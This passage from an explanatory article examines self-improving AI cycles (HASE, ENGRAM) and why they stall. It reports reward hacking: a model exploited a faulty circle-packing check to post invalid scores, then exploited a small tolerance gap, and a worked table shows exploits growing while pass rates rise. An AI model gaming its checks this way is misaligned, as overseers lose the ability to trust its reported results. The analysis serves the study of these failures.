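| Chinese criminal charges (% correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Program for a graphics chip (runtime in microseconds, lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Repair of gene-activity data (score from 0 to 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Training helped every time, and it made the chip program about 12 times as fast. But the legal result is suspect because Hebbar and colleagues calculated the training reward by running each program the model wrote to classify cases on the test cases themselves. The 70.1% may therefore partly reflect programs that happened to suit those cases.

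In the gene-activity task, the model after training added two lines of code that rounded its estimates to whole numbers and removed negative ones, which makes sense because the data are counts of molecules. No earlier version of the harness had included this step. But once someone has seen the two lines, they can paste them into the old harness and get the benefit without the new weights. Training may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search for a better program. A fair comparison would give the untrained model as many attempts.

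*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its system, HASE, alternates between updating a harness and training the model that uses it. One small model, Qwen3-8B, solves tasks and edits its own harness, but each edit affects only the attempt in which the model made it. At the end of each phase, a fixed program tests the most promising edits and adds the best one to the harness. The model then trains inside the new harness during the next phase.

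One of its tasks is the Heilbronn problem. The model writes a program that places 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. By phase 8, counting from zero, the run with training had reached a score of 0.0361, while a run with frozen weights but a repaired harness levelled off at 0.0219. This is good evidence that training helped, although it compares only one run of each kind.

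The paper lists three phases for both text classification and finding signals in share prices, but it also prints a share-price prompt from phase 8. On a test of matching symptoms to diseases, HASE raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 87.0%, compared with 59.4% for the original model with five examples in its prompt. The 87.0% comes from the trained model in its new harness, so it doesn't show how much the training and the harness each contributed.

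### When can the company delete its notes?

The store of notes grows as the cycle continues. Notes about lessons the model has already learned waste tokens and can interfere with useful notes, but deleting them too early brings back the old mistakes. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two separate decisions, with one check before training and another after.

The first check decides which skills the model should train on. A skill qualifies if the model already performs it well enough, or if the store holds at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger teacher. Without the second condition, the model would never train on skills it can't yet perform. Removing that condition lowered success in AlfWorld, the simulation of household chores, from 90.3% to 85.8%. Because the system relies on the teacher's demonstrations, it isn't improving entirely on its own.

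The second check determines which records to remove. To pass, the trained model without the records must do about as well as the original model with them on questions kept out of training, and it must also reach a minimum score. The researchers tried this with 600 records for HotpotQA, a test of questions that require facts from several documents. Three of the five skills passed. On one of the others, the trained model did better than the original but still scored below the minimum, so the records for that skill stayed.

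| What happens to the records after training | Records still available | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 600 | 71.1 |
| Remove records for skills that pass the check | 269 | 70.9 |
| Remove the same number at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Remove records for every skill that the model trained on | 13 | 66.8 |

Every row uses the same model with the same weights. Yang and colleagues had trained it on all five skills, yet removing nearly all the records lowered its score by 4.3 points. The model therefore still relied on its records after training. The check identified 331 records whose removal barely lowered the score.

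These experiments used a single round of training. With more rounds, the check would have to cover old skills too, because a later update could damage a skill whose records had already been removed. Yang and colleagues archive the records instead of deleting them, so a company could restore them.

### Why the cycle stops

The cycle needs some way to select good results. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability p, and a check accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the successor reproduces the accepted answers in the same proportions, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), by a/b. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds, so a 20% success rate would rise to 43%, 69% and then 87% over three rounds. If a equals b, the check does no better than random selection, and the success rate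 stays the same no matter how many rounds are run.

An imperfect check also creates a more serious problem, because some wrong answers may pass every time. For example, in one HASE task, the model had to pack circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Luo and colleagues deliberately started with a faulty check that didn't test whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model soon found packings that scored 35.46, although the best known valid score is about 2.636. These packings scored zero on a separate, correct check.

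HASE queries that outside judge only at the end of a phase. When the two scores disagree, the model has to repair its own check, and the system accepts the repair only if it brings the check closer to the judge. The first repair added the missing rules. The model later exploited a smaller fault, a tolerance that let circles overlap by about a hundred-millionth of the square's width, and a second repair fixed it. After that, the model reached a valid score of 2.635983, which matches the best known result. Luo and colleagues note that agreement on the cases seen so far doesn't prove the check correct for future ones. The method also depends on a reliable judge, which many tasks lack.

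Such a fault can remain hidden while the results improve. Imagine a model whose answers are right 20% of the time and ordinary mistakes 79% of the time. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that exploit a gap in the check. The check accepts 90% of the right answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and all of the exploits. If each successor again copies the accepted answers exactly, the shares develop like this:

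| Rounds of training | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Exploits | Share that passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| 3 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 90% |
| 10 | 87% | 0% | 13% | 91% |
| 29 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 95% |

The pass rate rises in every row, but the share of right answers is highest after three rounds and then falls. A company that looked only at its own check would see steady progress. To notice the decline, it would have to test some answers in another way, for instance by having an accountant review a random sample of invoices.

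Changing the harness and the weights together can make this worse. Hebbar and colleagues warn that if both adapt to the same fixed check, the harness may settle on methods that the current model can exploit, while the model trains on data from a harness that will soon change. The pair can then score well but fail as soon as either one changes.

Bad advice can also survive many rounds without affecting the score much. In the share-price task, HASE's model wrote itself a prompt that recommended using news sentiment and social media activity, but the programs it had to write received only prices and trading volumes. Similar advice was still in the prompt at phase 8, and it would have been harder to find if it had been trained into the weights.

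The cycle can also reduce the variety of a model's answers, and a harness gains nothing from choosing among 16 identical ones. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their model's score with one attempt but lowered it with 256, so a successor may give its own harness fewer distinct answers to choose from. Rare methods can also disappear by chance. If a model uses an approach in one solution out of 100, a training set of 100 solutions will miss it about 37% of the time. A successor that copied only that set would no longer use the approach, and neither would any model trained on its output. Keeping examples from earlier rounds, or adding work by people and other models, reduces this risk.

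Only some kinds of variety help, though. When Wang and colleagues made the harness's prompts more varied before training their image model on them, the average score fell slightly, from 65.1 to 64.4.

Even with a perfect check and plenty of variety, the gains may shrink with each round. If each round adds f times as much as the previous one, and f is below 1, the total gain can't exceed the first gain divided by 1 − f. With a first gain of 10 points and f = 0.7, the cycle levels off about 33 points above its start. If f stays above 1, each round adds more than the one before, which is what people usually mean by a self-sustaining loop. In the image experiment, the second set of skills added 0.72 times as much as the first, but two rounds are too few to show a trend.

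Progress can end in two ways, which call for different remedies. In AlphaGo Zero, search still chose much better moves than the network, but the network could no longer learn from them. A larger network might have helped, and the program could still use search when it played. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, using the plan–solve harness again with the trained model didn't improve its average score in maths, so more training on that harness's output would have taught the model little. The next step in that case is a better harness, harder problems or information from outside.

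For the billing company, that information comes mostly from its reviewer. Each new model makes fewer of the mistakes the reviewer can see, so the reviewer makes fewer corrections. More and more of the remaining mistakes are ones the reviewer misses too, and the company will then train the next model on them as examples of good work.
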